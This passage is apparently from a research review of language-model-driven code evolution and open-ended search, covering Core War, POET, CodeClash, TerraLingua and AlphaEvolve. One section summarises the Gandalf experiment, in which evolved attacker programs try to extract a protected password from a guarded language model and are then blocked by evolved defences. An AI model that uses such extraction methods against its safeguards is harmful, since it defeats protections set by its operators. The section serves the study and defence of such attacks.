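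The full system addresses this by adding opponents. Kumar and colleagues ran it from 96 different human-written starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human programs that the search was not trying to beat at that point. They defined a champion's generality as the share of these programs that it beat or tied. Average generality rose from round to round, so fighting a small but changing set of opponents made programs better against others they had not met. One champion, which the language model named Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 80% of the human programs and tied another 4%. Kumar and colleagues chose it as a strong example, so it doesn't show how well the method usually does.

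In an average of 1,920 grids, programs that ran many processes scored highest, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every process to win. Among programs with few processes, those that spread over more of the core did better. The average mixes scores against different opponents, so Kumar and colleagues treat it only as a rough guide to what made programs strong.

### Similar behaviour, different code

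The 96 runs began with different programs, yet their champions came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues listed each champion's scores against all the human-written test programs, and these lists varied less from champion to champion over the rounds. To compare the code itself, they used an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. By that measure, the champions from different runs stayed as varied as before. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution in nature, where birds and bats separately evolved wings with different structures.

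The convergence is weak. It does not appear in every run and becomes visible only when many runs are combined. On the curve that Kumar and colleagues fitted, complete convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Some of the convergence may also follow from success alone. Two programs that beat every human-written opponent would have nearly the same list of scores even if one won by bombing and the other by copying itself, so the lists have less room to differ as generality rises.

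Champions within a single run also changed less between rounds as the run went on, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the total. The newest program is half of the opposition when there are two opponents, but only a tenth when there are ten. The task barely changes in later rounds, so a champion that did well in the previous round needs few changes. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that Core War has run out of good strategies.

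The runs produced more robust programs, but the programs drifted towards the same general-purpose behaviour instead of branching into more and more kinds. Selecting programs against a growing list of rivals therefore seems to be a good way to make them robust, but less promising for producing the endless variety that open-ended search aims for.

A program's code still gives some clue to its strength. A linear model given only an embedding of a champion's code explained about 44% of the variation in generality, or 46% with a larger embedding model. Measuring generality directly takes battles against 317 opponents, so predicting it from the code could help screen out weak candidates with less computation, although the predictions would leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

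### Going round in circles

An arms race can also continue without making progress. If each new champion only has to beat the one before it, a copier can replace a bomber, a scanner can replace the copier, and another bomber can replace the scanner. After three rounds, the search has returned to bombers.

Kumar and colleagues looked for such loops by counting triplets in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They varied how many earlier champions each round included. Raising the number from one to ten, as in their full version, cut the total count of these triplets by 77%. The example shows why, since the second bomber would now have to survive the copier as well as the scanner. However, generality rose even when new programs faced only the latest champion, so programs can improve against outsiders despite some cycling.

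Keeping old champions as opponents makes the contest less realistic, because they never respond to the program that beats them. Coevolution usually means that all parties are changing, so Digital Red Queen is only a partial case. Its set of opponents grows, but each opponent stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues leave to future work a version in which many programs adapt at the same time. In *Import AI 440*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects the world itself to come to resemble Core War, with millions of AI agents competing, but an experiment with fixed opponents in a sealed memory cannot test that prediction.

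### When both sides change

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) used language models to evolve two opposing populations of programs. It compared several ways of deciding what to write next and what to keep.

The simplest version has one program per side. The model is given both programs and the result of their contest, rewrites one to do better, then does the same for the other. Another version uses novelty search, with an archive for each side and a language model to judge whether a program is new. Dharna and colleagues favour a version that combines the two. It adds new kinds of program to the archive, but when a new program too closely resembles an existing one, it keeps whichever performs better. This works like MAP-Elites without a grid, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. Instead, the system uses embeddings to find the nearest program in the archive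 and a language model to decide whether the difference matters.

They also included a control in which they showed the model a previous program and asked for a new one, without revealing how the previous one had performed. If the control's programs do as well as the others, competition has added little to what the model could already write.

Their first task, Car Tag, is a chase on an endless plane. The pursuer is faster but can turn only in a wide curve, while the evader is slower but can turn at will. The evader scores the fraction of the 1,000 available steps that it takes the pursuer to catch it, and the pursuer scores the rest, so a capture at step 300 gives the evader 0.3 and the pursuer 0.7. Each method used GPT-4o to generate 250 programs per side, starting each side from one simple human-written program.

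The programs used techniques from many parts of computer science. Some estimated the opponent's next position from its past movements, some searched through possible future moves, and some evaders generated imaginary targets to hide beside or avoid. The best pursuers were elaborate and often ran their own search at every step, while the best evaders mostly just predicted where the pursuer was heading and went elsewhere.

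In a tournament between the best programs from each method, only the combined version had both strong pursuers and strong evaders, but the differences were not statistically significant. The simplest version produced the highest-rated evader. Even the control, which never received a score, wrote pursuers that beat two designed by people. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included many chasing algorithms from textbooks and public code. This task therefore provides only weak evidence that playing against an improving rival made the best programs better.

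The combined version did better on a measure that rewards variety as well as strength. Dharna and colleagues placed all the programs on a map of 625 cells according to the embeddings of their code, kept the best program in each cell and averaged the scores, counting empty cells as zero. But the map measures variety in code, which may not reflect variety in behaviour. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues used the same embedding model and found that code could stay varied while behaviour grew more alike. Dharna and colleagues do show chases in which the programs move in visibly different ways.

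Their other task, Gandalf, gave the model less to draw on. In it, an attacking program tries to extract a secret password from a language model that has been told to protect it. The search first evolved attackers against seven fixed levels of defence. Levels 3 and 4 check the model's replies, levels 5 and 6 check incoming requests, and level 7 combines all of these checks. Every method beat the first two levels. The remaining results, given as median success rates over four runs, were as follows:

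| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and performance combined | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Performance only | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Control without results | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback clearly mattered here. Level 7 stopped every method because attacks that passed the request checks tended to fail the reply checks, and vice versa. The archives had a specialist for each of the other levels, but no single attacker could beat all of levels 3 to 6. Collections of evolved Core War programs could likewise beat more opponents jointly than any one program could alone.

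Dharna and colleagues then had their methods write new defences, rejecting any that failed to answer harmless questions so that a defence could not win by refusing everything. Within ten iterations, each method had blocked all 18 strong attackers in the test set, and so had the control. Dharna and colleagues conclude that self-play would probably fix such vulnerabilities as soon as it found them. But those attackers came from the earlier experiment and could not adapt to the new defences. The result shows that known attacks were easy to block in this game, but not what a longer exchange between attackers and defenders would have produced.

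### Models that revise their code between matches

In both of these systems, a search decides which programs survive. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) studies competition without such a search. Each language model manages one codebase for a whole tournament. In every round, it has up to 30 turns to edit the code before its codebase plays the opponent's. A losing codebase is not replaced, so any improvement depends on the model's own judgement about what went wrong and how to fix it.

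The model has no memory of earlier rounds except what it wrote into the codebase. It can read the logs of past matches but normally can't see the opponent's code. There are six arenas:

- BattleSnake, in which snakes try to outlive each other on a grid
- Core War
- Halite, a contest for resources
- Poker, in the form of no-limit Texas Hold'em
- RoboCode, in which tanks fight
- RobotRumble, a battle between teams of robots

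Yang and colleagues tested eight models from 2025. Each of the 28 pairs played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in every arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, ahead of GPT-5 and o3, and won about 70% of its tournaments. No model led in every arena. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well ahead in Core War but fourth in Poker.

Models that fell behind usually stayed behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those right after a loss. For o3 the figures were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models fail to rethink a strategy that isn't working. That may be true, but part of the drop occurs because a model loses more often to strong opponents and then meets the same opponent in the next round.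 A program that never changed, always beat half its opponents and always lost to the rest would win 50% of its rounds overall and none after a loss.

The models' behaviour while editing is better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each round's edits were based on anything in the logs or tests that the model had looked at. For all the models except the two Claude ones, more than 65% of rounds contained edits that were not, and for o3 it was almost 80%. Models often decided why they had lost after reading the first lines of one log, although the decisive moment came later. In BattleSnake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for a loss in 46% of rounds. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in more than half of all rounds (56%), while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one in five. Three of the researchers labelled 100 cases by hand, and their majority label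 matched GPT-5's in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question.

Seeing the opponent's code did not help much either. In one Core War test, three models could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds, and its share of wins fell slightly. GPT-5 looked at it in only 13% of rounds, and its share rose by almost eight percentage points. The test covered only three models, with ten tournaments per pair, so these shifts could be partly noise, but they are not evidence that the models were designing replies to particular opponents.

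The code did keep changing. Yang and colleagues compared the BattleSnake programs a model wrote in ten tournaments against the same opponent, and found that they grew less alike with every round. GPT-5's average similarity score fell from 0.41 in the first round to 0.16 in the last. They describe this as creativity, but the score measures how much the programs' text overlaps, and a model that added untested code in each round would also produce programs that grew less alike.

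### How good are the winners?

Beating a rival shows only that one program is better than another. Two evenly matched programs that improve at the same rate will each still win half the time, just as they would if neither improved. To find out whether programs have improved, researchers need to test them against opponents from outside the contest, as Kumar and colleagues did with human-written programs.

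Yang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a program written by a human expert, and conclude that top models lose every round to expert programmers. Their own larger test had more mixed results. They collected 264 human-written programs for Core War and 58 for RobotRumble and ranked each group from weakest to strongest. A model starts with the weakest human program as its code and plays seven rounds against each opponent in turn. If it wins enough rounds, including the last, it advances to the next opponent with its revised code. The table shows the highest-ranked human program each model defeated in its best run out of five, along with the model's Elo rating from contests between models. A lead of 400 Elo points means expected odds of ten to one.

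| | Core War: Elo against models | Core War: highest human rank beaten (of 264) | RobotRumble: Elo against models | RobotRumble: highest human rank beaten (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

No model finished either ladder, but GPT-5 mini stopped one place short of the top in RobotRumble and four short in Core War. Most runs ended when the model lost the final round to an opponent that had not outplayed it throughout.

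For these four models, the order on the ladders is also close to the reverse of their order against each other, so a program's record against its rivals was a poor guide to how it would do against human programs. Yang and colleagues call the two sets of rankings broadly consistent, but these figures don't clearly support that. One possible explanation is that the ladders give models more time to revise their code. A model that gets past 260 Core War opponents has had more than 1,800 rounds, compared with 15 in a tournament, and each new opponent is usually only a little stronger than the last. Changing the scaffold had little effect. When the researchers gave three of the models a richer set of editing tools, no score moved by more than two places.

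A smaller contest with slightly newer models suggests that some of them do learn from their matches. In *LLM Skirmish*, five models wrote a new script in each of five rounds, and from the second round on they could see earlier results. The contest was repeated until every model had 25 scripts. All 125 scripts then played each other, 7,750 matches in total, so a script from round 5 faced the same field as one from round 1, and a model's progress could not be hidden by its rivals improving too. Average win rates rose by 20% between the first and last rounds for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for GLM 4.7, 7% for GPT 5.2 and 6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro had a win rate of 70% in the first round but made no comparable gain afterwards. Because the scripts only played each other, the results don't show how well they would do against a good human player.

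## How can an environment keep setting new challenges, and does the novelty last?

Rivals supply new problems, but only within the rules of their game. A program that beats every opponent at Core War has learned only Core War. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that competing at Go or at shoving an opponent off a pedestal will never produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics. A fixed task without rivals stops being useful even sooner, because a learner that has mastered it gains nothing from more practice. An open-ended search therefore has to change the tasks as well as the learners.

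An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, did this by evolving mazes alongside neural networks that tried to solve them. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex, but the algorithm discarded any maze that no current network could solve, even if a little training would have been enough. It also never pushed a network to do better on a maze it had already solved. POET, which Wang and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs, adds training to this scheme.

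### Terrain and walker evolve together

POET's world is a two-dimensional obstacle course for a simulated two-legged robot. A small neural network reads the robot's sensors and drives its hips and knees. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses some for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the far end with at least 230 points. A few numbers describe each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the stairs, and the roughness of the ground.

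A run starts with a single pair, flat ground and an untrained walker. POET then repeats three operations.

1. **Create terrains.** A terrain may have offspring once its walker scores 200 on it. POET copies the terrain and changes some of its numbers, for example by making the stumps 0.2 units taller or the gaps 0.4 units wider. It tries a walker on each copy and discards the copy if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it favours terrains unlike those it has already produced. At most 20 terrains stay active, and newcomers push out the oldest.
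2. **Train walkers.** Each walker practises on its own terrain. POET makes 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored well: θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ. Here θ is the network's list of weights, εᵢ the random change in copy i, σ the size of the changes, E the score on the terrain, n the number of copies and α the size of the step.
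3. **Transfer walkers.** At regular intervals POET tries the walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

The lower limit of 50 is far below the 230 points needed to solve a course, so POET accepts terrains that no walker can finish yet. This is the main change from the maze experiment.

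Transfer can help in ways that a person planning the training would probably miss. In one run, the first walker learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new terrain with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this upright walker back to the flat ground, where it replaced the croucher and kept improving. It reached a score of 349 there, while the original crouching walker reached only 309 after the same amount of training.

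### What direct training could not reach

Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours were necessary by training new walkers directly on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method, with five attempts per course and up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores ranged from 13.6 on a course with high stumps to 39.6 on rough ground. Most of these walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle. Freezing is a local optimum because a walker loses 100 points if it falls but none if it stands still.

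A fairer comparison is with a graded series of lessons. Wang and colleagues started a walker on flat ground and made the obstacles harder, towards those of one of POET's courses, each time the walker scored 200. The walker got as many training steps as POET had used on that course and all its ancestors. They graded the courses by how many of three thresholds each one exceeded: stumps of 2.4 units, gaps of 6 and roughness of 4.5. (The standard version of this test has values of 2, 3 and 1.) The lessons often succeeded on courses that exceeded one threshold but fell well short on those that exceeded two or three. POET also needed its transfers to solve courses that exceeded all three thresholds, and it solved none of these when the researchers switched transfers off.

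This is strong evidence that a direct route can miss what a branching search finds. It is weaker evidence that POET is the better way to solve a given problem, because the comparison included only courses that POET had both created and solved. Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

### Who decides what counts as new?

The difficulty of POET's terrains is also limited, because every obstacle has a maximum size and the robot's body limits how wide a gap it can jump. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle sizes with a small neural network that takes a position along the course and returns the height of the ground there. This network can produce far more varied and detailed terrain.

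But the obstacle sizes had a second use, which was to tell POET whether a terrain was new. Enhanced POET instead judges a terrain by how it ranks the walkers. Suppose that three walkers score 200, 250 and 280 on flat ground, and that the first does worst because it wastes energy by holding one leg up. On a course with stumps the raised leg helps, and the scores are 150, 90 and 60. Enhanced POET replaces the scores with ranks spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5:

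| | Walker 1 | Walker 2 | Walker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stumps | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The distance between the two rows is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, the maximum possible with three walkers. If all three do worse on a bumpier field but keep the same order, its distance from flat ground is 0, so it doesn't count as new. The algorithm clips very low and very high scores before ranking, because total failure and complete mastery give little information about learning. A terrain's novelty is its average distance from the five nearest terrains, past or present.

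This measure doesn't depend on specific features such as stumps or gaps, so it could work for other kinds of task. But it can only detect differences that show up in how existing agents perform. If a new terrain requires a skill that none of them has begun to learn, they may rank much as they did on an old one.

OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune released in 2024, widens the range of tasks much further by having a language model write them as code. The model receives descriptions of earlier tasks, proposes a new one and writes a program for the simulated world, including the reward and a test of success. A language model then compares the proposal with similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. If the task is accepted, an agent trains on it, and the result informs later proposals. In principle, the system can set any task that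 its simulator can run.

A generator this free needs a filter, because it could otherwise produce corridors of slightly different lengths forever. But the filter reflects someone's taste. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "models of human notions of interestingness", and a language model gets those notions from what people have written and from the choices of the company that trained it. That may suit a designer who wants tasks people would find worthwhile, but it could steer the search away from useful tasks that look dull or strange. *TerraLingua* also argues that such a filter changes the course of the search it evaluates. Some later systems let the evaluators evolve along with the agents, which raises other difficulties.

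### Two ways to count novelty

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed the oldest widely used measure, evolutionary activity statistics, in the early 1990s. The researcher chooses what to track, such as genes or whole genotypes, and gives each one a counter aᵢ, which rises by one for every time step in which it is present. The researcher then calculates three quantities from the counters.

- Total activity is A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), summed over the genes present at time t.
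- Mean activity is A(t)/D(t), where D(t) is the number of different genes present.
- New activity includes only genes whose counters have just passed a threshold. It adds up those counters and divides by D(t).

Selection should keep useful genes in a population for longer than chance would. To decide how long a gene must last to count as useful, Bedau and his colleagues later used a "neutral shadow", a copy of the run with the same births, deaths and mutations, but with the parents chosen at random. If almost no gene in the shadow lasts for 50 steps, a gene that lasts for 51 in the real run probably survived because it was useful. In a population that keeps innovating, new genes keep passing this threshold.

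Wang and colleagues call such efforts thought-provoking but say there is still no satisfying way to measure innovation. For Enhanced POET, they count the new environments that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents when created and that an agent eventually solved. Suppose that a run creates ten suitable terrains in each of three periods, and that the agents solve seven from the first period, six from the second and one from the third. The total number of terrains created rises steadily from 10 to 20 to 30, but the count goes from 7 to 13 to 14, which shows that the search has nearly stalled.

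Unlike a plain tally of new terrains, this count excludes those that are trivial or impossible. It doesn't measure how much the solved terrains differ, so thirteen of them might represent thirteen ways of moving or just variations on a single jump. Wang and colleagues call their results a definitive demonstration of open-endedness, but a count that is still rising when a run ends shows only that the search had not stalled by then.

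### When agents add to the environment themselves

*TerraLingua* has no generator that sets tasks. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with 50 units of energy and at most 100 time steps to live. They lose one unit per step and regain energy by eating. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, steal it from one or use it to produce a child, which inherits a slightly altered list of personality traits. All the agents use the same 32-billion-parameter language model from DeepSeek. Its weights never change, so anything that accumulates has to do so outside the model, in short texts that agents leave on the grid for others to read, edit, carry off or destroy.

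Agents wrote greetings, food maps, survival guides and schemes for sharing energy. Late in one run, the texts included calls for independence and orders for everyone to report to a command post. These texts create new challenges for the agents, as new terrains do in POET.

The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for at most 3,000 steps per run. Two Claude models then read the logs, scored each text from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with everything written before it, and worked out which earlier texts had influenced it. The table gives average results for five of the versions. A chain is a series of texts in which each one influenced the next.

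| | Steps survived | Texts per agent | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
| Agents cannot see the texts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |
| Agents remember 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| The same, with plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |
| No advice about setting their own goals | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |

In another version, the instructions urged agents to create and innovate. These agents wrote 9.6 texts each but neglected food and children, and their societies died out after 108 steps on average.

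Most texts scored zero for novelty. In the standard version only 0.21% scored above 4.2, compared with 1.06% in the version with plentiful food. The novelty scores therefore don't show that the standard version was the most open-ended, though *TerraLingua*'s definition of open-endedness also requires later work to build on earlier work. One of the texts that scored a full 5 was "Hello, I'm alive!", which an agent wrote at step 0, when there was almost nothing to compare it with.

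The chains are a more direct test of that requirement, but their length depends on how long a society lasts. Dividing the average longest chain by the average survival time gives about 10 links per 100 steps in the standard version and about 25 in the two versions with longer memory. By that rough measure, longer memory helped agents build on earlier work while their societies survived. The researchers instead normalize the chains by the longest chain in each run, and find that the standard version scores higher.

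The version with invisible texts provides the most useful comparison. Its societies lived longest but produced by far the shortest chains, which is good evidence that readable texts help ideas accumulate. No agent in that version could read a text once it was on the grid, yet the Claude models acting as judge still found chains of about 51 links. Some influence could have passed through messages or an agent's own notes, but the models may also have mistaken resemblance for descent. The chains in the other versions may include some of the same error.

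### When the search rewards novelty directly

Another approach is to breed whole worlds and keep those that behave differently. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) does this with Petri Dish neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells change according to the state of their neighbours. In this version, several small neural networks compete for the cells. Each network takes a cell and its neighbours as input and proposes a change, along with values for attack and defence. The cell's new state is a blend of the proposals, weighted by how well each network's attack matches up against the others' defences. A network keeps a cell only if its share is above 0.4, so at most two networks can hold the same cell. As the world runs, each network learns to take more cells.

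Left alone, such worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or fall to a single network. Berdica and colleagues therefore ran 30 worlds at once for 500 rounds. After each round they scored every world on two things:

- how far its pattern of territorial gains and losses was from the eight most similar patterns in an archive of earlier ones
- how different its images looked from those of the other 29 worlds, according to DINOv2, an image-recognition model

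Every five rounds, altered copies of the best-scoring quarter replaced the worst-scoring quarter. The copies inherited their parents' grid state and trained networks, so they continued from the same point.

The average score fell at first and then rose steadily in all nine runs, three each with three, five and seven networks per world. The researchers saw travelling spirals, clusters that shed smaller clusters that settled elsewhere, and blobs that kept a stable edge as they moved. Worlds with the original fixed settings produced noise, and a random search over settings found some regular cycles.

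The pictures suggest that selection led to behaviour that was hard to reach otherwise. The rising score is poor evidence that the novelty lasts, because selection rewarded that score. The archive also has a limited size and drops its oldest entries first, so a behaviour can count as new again once its entry is gone. Selection favoured high learning rates and small batches of training data, both of which make learning more erratic. Berdica and colleagues see this as a defence against stagnation, but it may also be an easy way to make a world look different from its neighbours.

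They also used two measures that did not affect selection. The first is the share of frames in which several networks coexist, which stayed close to 100%. The second multiplies the disorder of the grid by how well its image compresses, so it is near zero for both a uniform grid and pure noise. It averaged about 0.21, and in later rounds it stayed level within each run of a world. These results show that the worlds avoided collapse, but not that their complexity kept growing.

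### When the space is too large to exhaust

Hash Chemistry is designed so that the supply of possible variants never runs out. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any data into a number that looks random. Hiroki Sayama used one as an evaluator because it can score a pattern of any size. In *Hash Chemistry* (2026), Horiguchi and Sayama review this family of models and extend the latest, which works on a square grid. Each cell is empty or holds one of 1,000 types, and a group of touching filled cells counts as one individual. The computer picks two filled cells at random, finds the groups they belong to and scores both groups. It then copies the winner over the loser's position, while a few cells die or mutate.

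On grids up to 300 cells wide, the groups typically stayed at two or three cells. Their size hardly changed over 20,000 steps, but the number of different patterns that had ever been copied kept rising with no clear sign of levelling off. The system therefore looks open-ended in the variety of its patterns, but not in their size.

The count could keep rising because there are so many possible patterns. With 1,000 types, two touching cells can form 4 million patterns in their four possible arrangements, and three connected cells can form 20 billion in their 20. A grid 200 cells wide has 40,000 cells, and the rules allow roughly one contest per filled cell in each step, so 20,000 steps contain at most about 800 million contests. Even if every contest had produced a new pattern, most three-cell patterns would not have appeared. Mutation could therefore keep the count rising without any pattern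 being better than an earlier one or building on it. Running the model with winners chosen at random, like Bedau's neutral shadow, would show how much selection adds.

On larger grids, a group sometimes spread over most of the grid. Half of the ten runs ended this way at a width of 320, and none of the ten did at 300. The threshold is not sharp, since a finer scan found a few such runs at 302. Groups can spread this way because the computer picks contestants by drawing cells, so a group that holds s of the N filled cells enters a contest with probability 1 − (1 − s/N)², or about 2s/N when the group is small. With 10,000 filled cells, a group of 100 enters about 2% of contests and a group of three only 0.06%. Large groups therefore get more chances to copy themselves, and success comes to depend on size instead of the hash score.

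The edge of the grid normally limits this by cutting off any part of a copy that would extend past it. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges to remove this limit, a giant group took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids 200 cells wide. It always filled about 65% of the space, so it grew larger on larger grids. That growth came from a sampling rule and the shape of the boundary, and it ended when the giant ran out of room. A researcher who took size as a sign of complexity would have been misled.

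Changing how groups compete had a subtler effect. On a grid 100 cells wide, Horiguchi and Sayama decided some contests by hashing the two groups together, so the result depended on the particular pair. This allows rock-paper-scissors circles like the one among bombers, copiers and scanners in Core War. Runs produced the most distinct patterns when about 40% of contests were decided this way. When all of them were, the patterns stayed small and simple because none had a lasting advantage to build on. Limiting contests to nearby groups helped larger patterns evolve.

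### Can any measure settle the question?

These results support sceptics who distrust rising counts. In Hash Chemistry the number of patterns could rise because the space was enormous, and in the Petri Dish worlds the score rose because selection pushed it up. A levelling curve doesn't prove that innovation has stopped, either. An observer who tracked only group size on the small grids would have missed the growing variety.

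Such cases support the objection in *TerraLingua* to measures fixed in advance. The study instead has language models interpret the logs after the run, when they cannot influence the agents and the agents cannot tailor their behaviour to the evaluation. This removes the circularity of the Petri Dish experiment. But the researchers developed their list of behaviours and rating scales on early runs and then kept them fixed, which they had to do to compare versions. A surprise that fits none of the categories can be labelled "unexpected", but only if the model detects it. The measure is broader than a count of patterns, but it was still chosen beforehand and, much like OMNI-EPIC, depends on a language model's judgement of what is new.

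The objection weakens claims that a system is open-ended more than it weakens comparisons between systems. An imperfect measure is enough to show that texts build on each other more when agents can read them, or that POET solves harder courses with transfer than without it. In both cases, removing one part of the system lowered the result on the same measure. But no finite run can show that a system would go on for ever.

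The runs so far are also short. POET's longest run lasted 25,200 iterations, or about ten days on 256 processor cores, in a world with a known limit. *TerraLingua* stopped every run at 3,000 steps, and many of its societies died out long before that. The Petri Dish worlds ran for 500 rounds. The clearest example of sustained growth is the pattern count in Hash Chemistry, which showed no sign of levelling off over 20,000 steps, but most of the patterns counted are groups of two or three cells.

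## What have language models discovered by evolving code?

Many recent projects use a language model to mutate code, evolving it to solve problems that people choose rather than to produce endless novelty. The approach goes back to FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to pick as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each axis without any three lying on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). It also found better rules for packing items into bins.

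*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the system with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, drew millions of samples from small language models, and needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples, drawn from much stronger models, and can spend hours on a single test.

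### One candidate, from parent to archive

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains a neural network to recognise images. The user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that gives each version one or more scores. The starting program can be crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps.

1. It draws one program from its database as the parent, plus a few others as inspiration. In the example, the parent has an average score of 0.624 and an earlier program has 0.513.
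2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and a request for an improvement. The user can add equations, advice or research papers. A language model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and these evolve in a separate database.
3. The model replies with an edit, which lists exact pieces of old code and their replacements. Here it expands the network from three blocks of layers to six and switches to a training method that discourages large weights.
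4. The evaluator runs the new program on a small test to catch faulty code. If the result is good enough, harder tests follow.
5. The program goes into the database with its scores, and later rounds can draw it as a parent.

AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, which are separate subpopulations that evolve mostly on their own, so one early success can't crowd out every alternative. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features that help keep the stored programs varied. To mutate programs, the original system used a fast Gemini model for most proposals and a slower, more capable one for occasional better ideas.

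### Which problems suit the method

The evaluator has to score thousands of programs without human help, so answers must be much easier to check than to find. Novikov and colleagues leave out any task that needs manual experiments. The score should also rise a little when a program gets a little closer to the goal. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score that counts touching cylinders doesn't change when two others move closer together but still don't touch. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster.

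Another of their problems meets both conditions. Take a function f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 that is never negative, and calculate

R(f) = (the largest value of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx over all t) / (∫ f(x) dx)².

Mathematicians want to know the largest constant C that R never falls below. Any single function gives an upper bound, because C can't be greater than that function's R. If f is 1 everywhere on the interval, R = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives π/2, or about 1.571, which mathematicians once thought was the best possible. By 2025 the record was about 1.510, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053. A computer can quickly calculate R for a function made of flat steps, and small changes to the steps change R only slightly. Anyone can confirm a record by repeating the calculation. Raising the lower bound, which stood at 1.28, takes a different kind of search because no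 single function can prove a lower bound.

For this and most of their other problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved search programs instead of the answers themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best answer so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs from early in the evolution tend to make large changes to the answer, and later ones make finer adjustments. Beating the old record for R cost a few dollars with the cheapest model.

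When researchers wanted a general rule instead of a single answer, they asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every size of the problem and scored the program on many sizes. These programs generalised better when the researchers gave AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes.

### New mathematical results

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. It multiplies individual numbers 48 times, while the schoolbook method does so 64 times. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4 × 4 matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

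The search started from a standard program that looks for such methods by gradually adjusting numbers. The evaluator ran each evolved version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it achieved them. It also rounded the entries of each method to whole or half numbers, so that a success would be exact. The changes to the program accumulated over 15 mutations and included adding random noise and penalising entries far from whole or half numbers. Novikov and colleagues published the finished methods, so anyone can check them by multiplying them out.

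They call the result the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years, and the words "in this setting" matter. An earlier DeepMind system had already found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Shmuel Winograd had also published a method in 1968 that takes 48. It uses an identity for multiplying a row a by a column b:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₃ + b₄)(a₄ + b₃) − a₁a₂ − a₃a₄ − b₁b₂ − b₃b₄.

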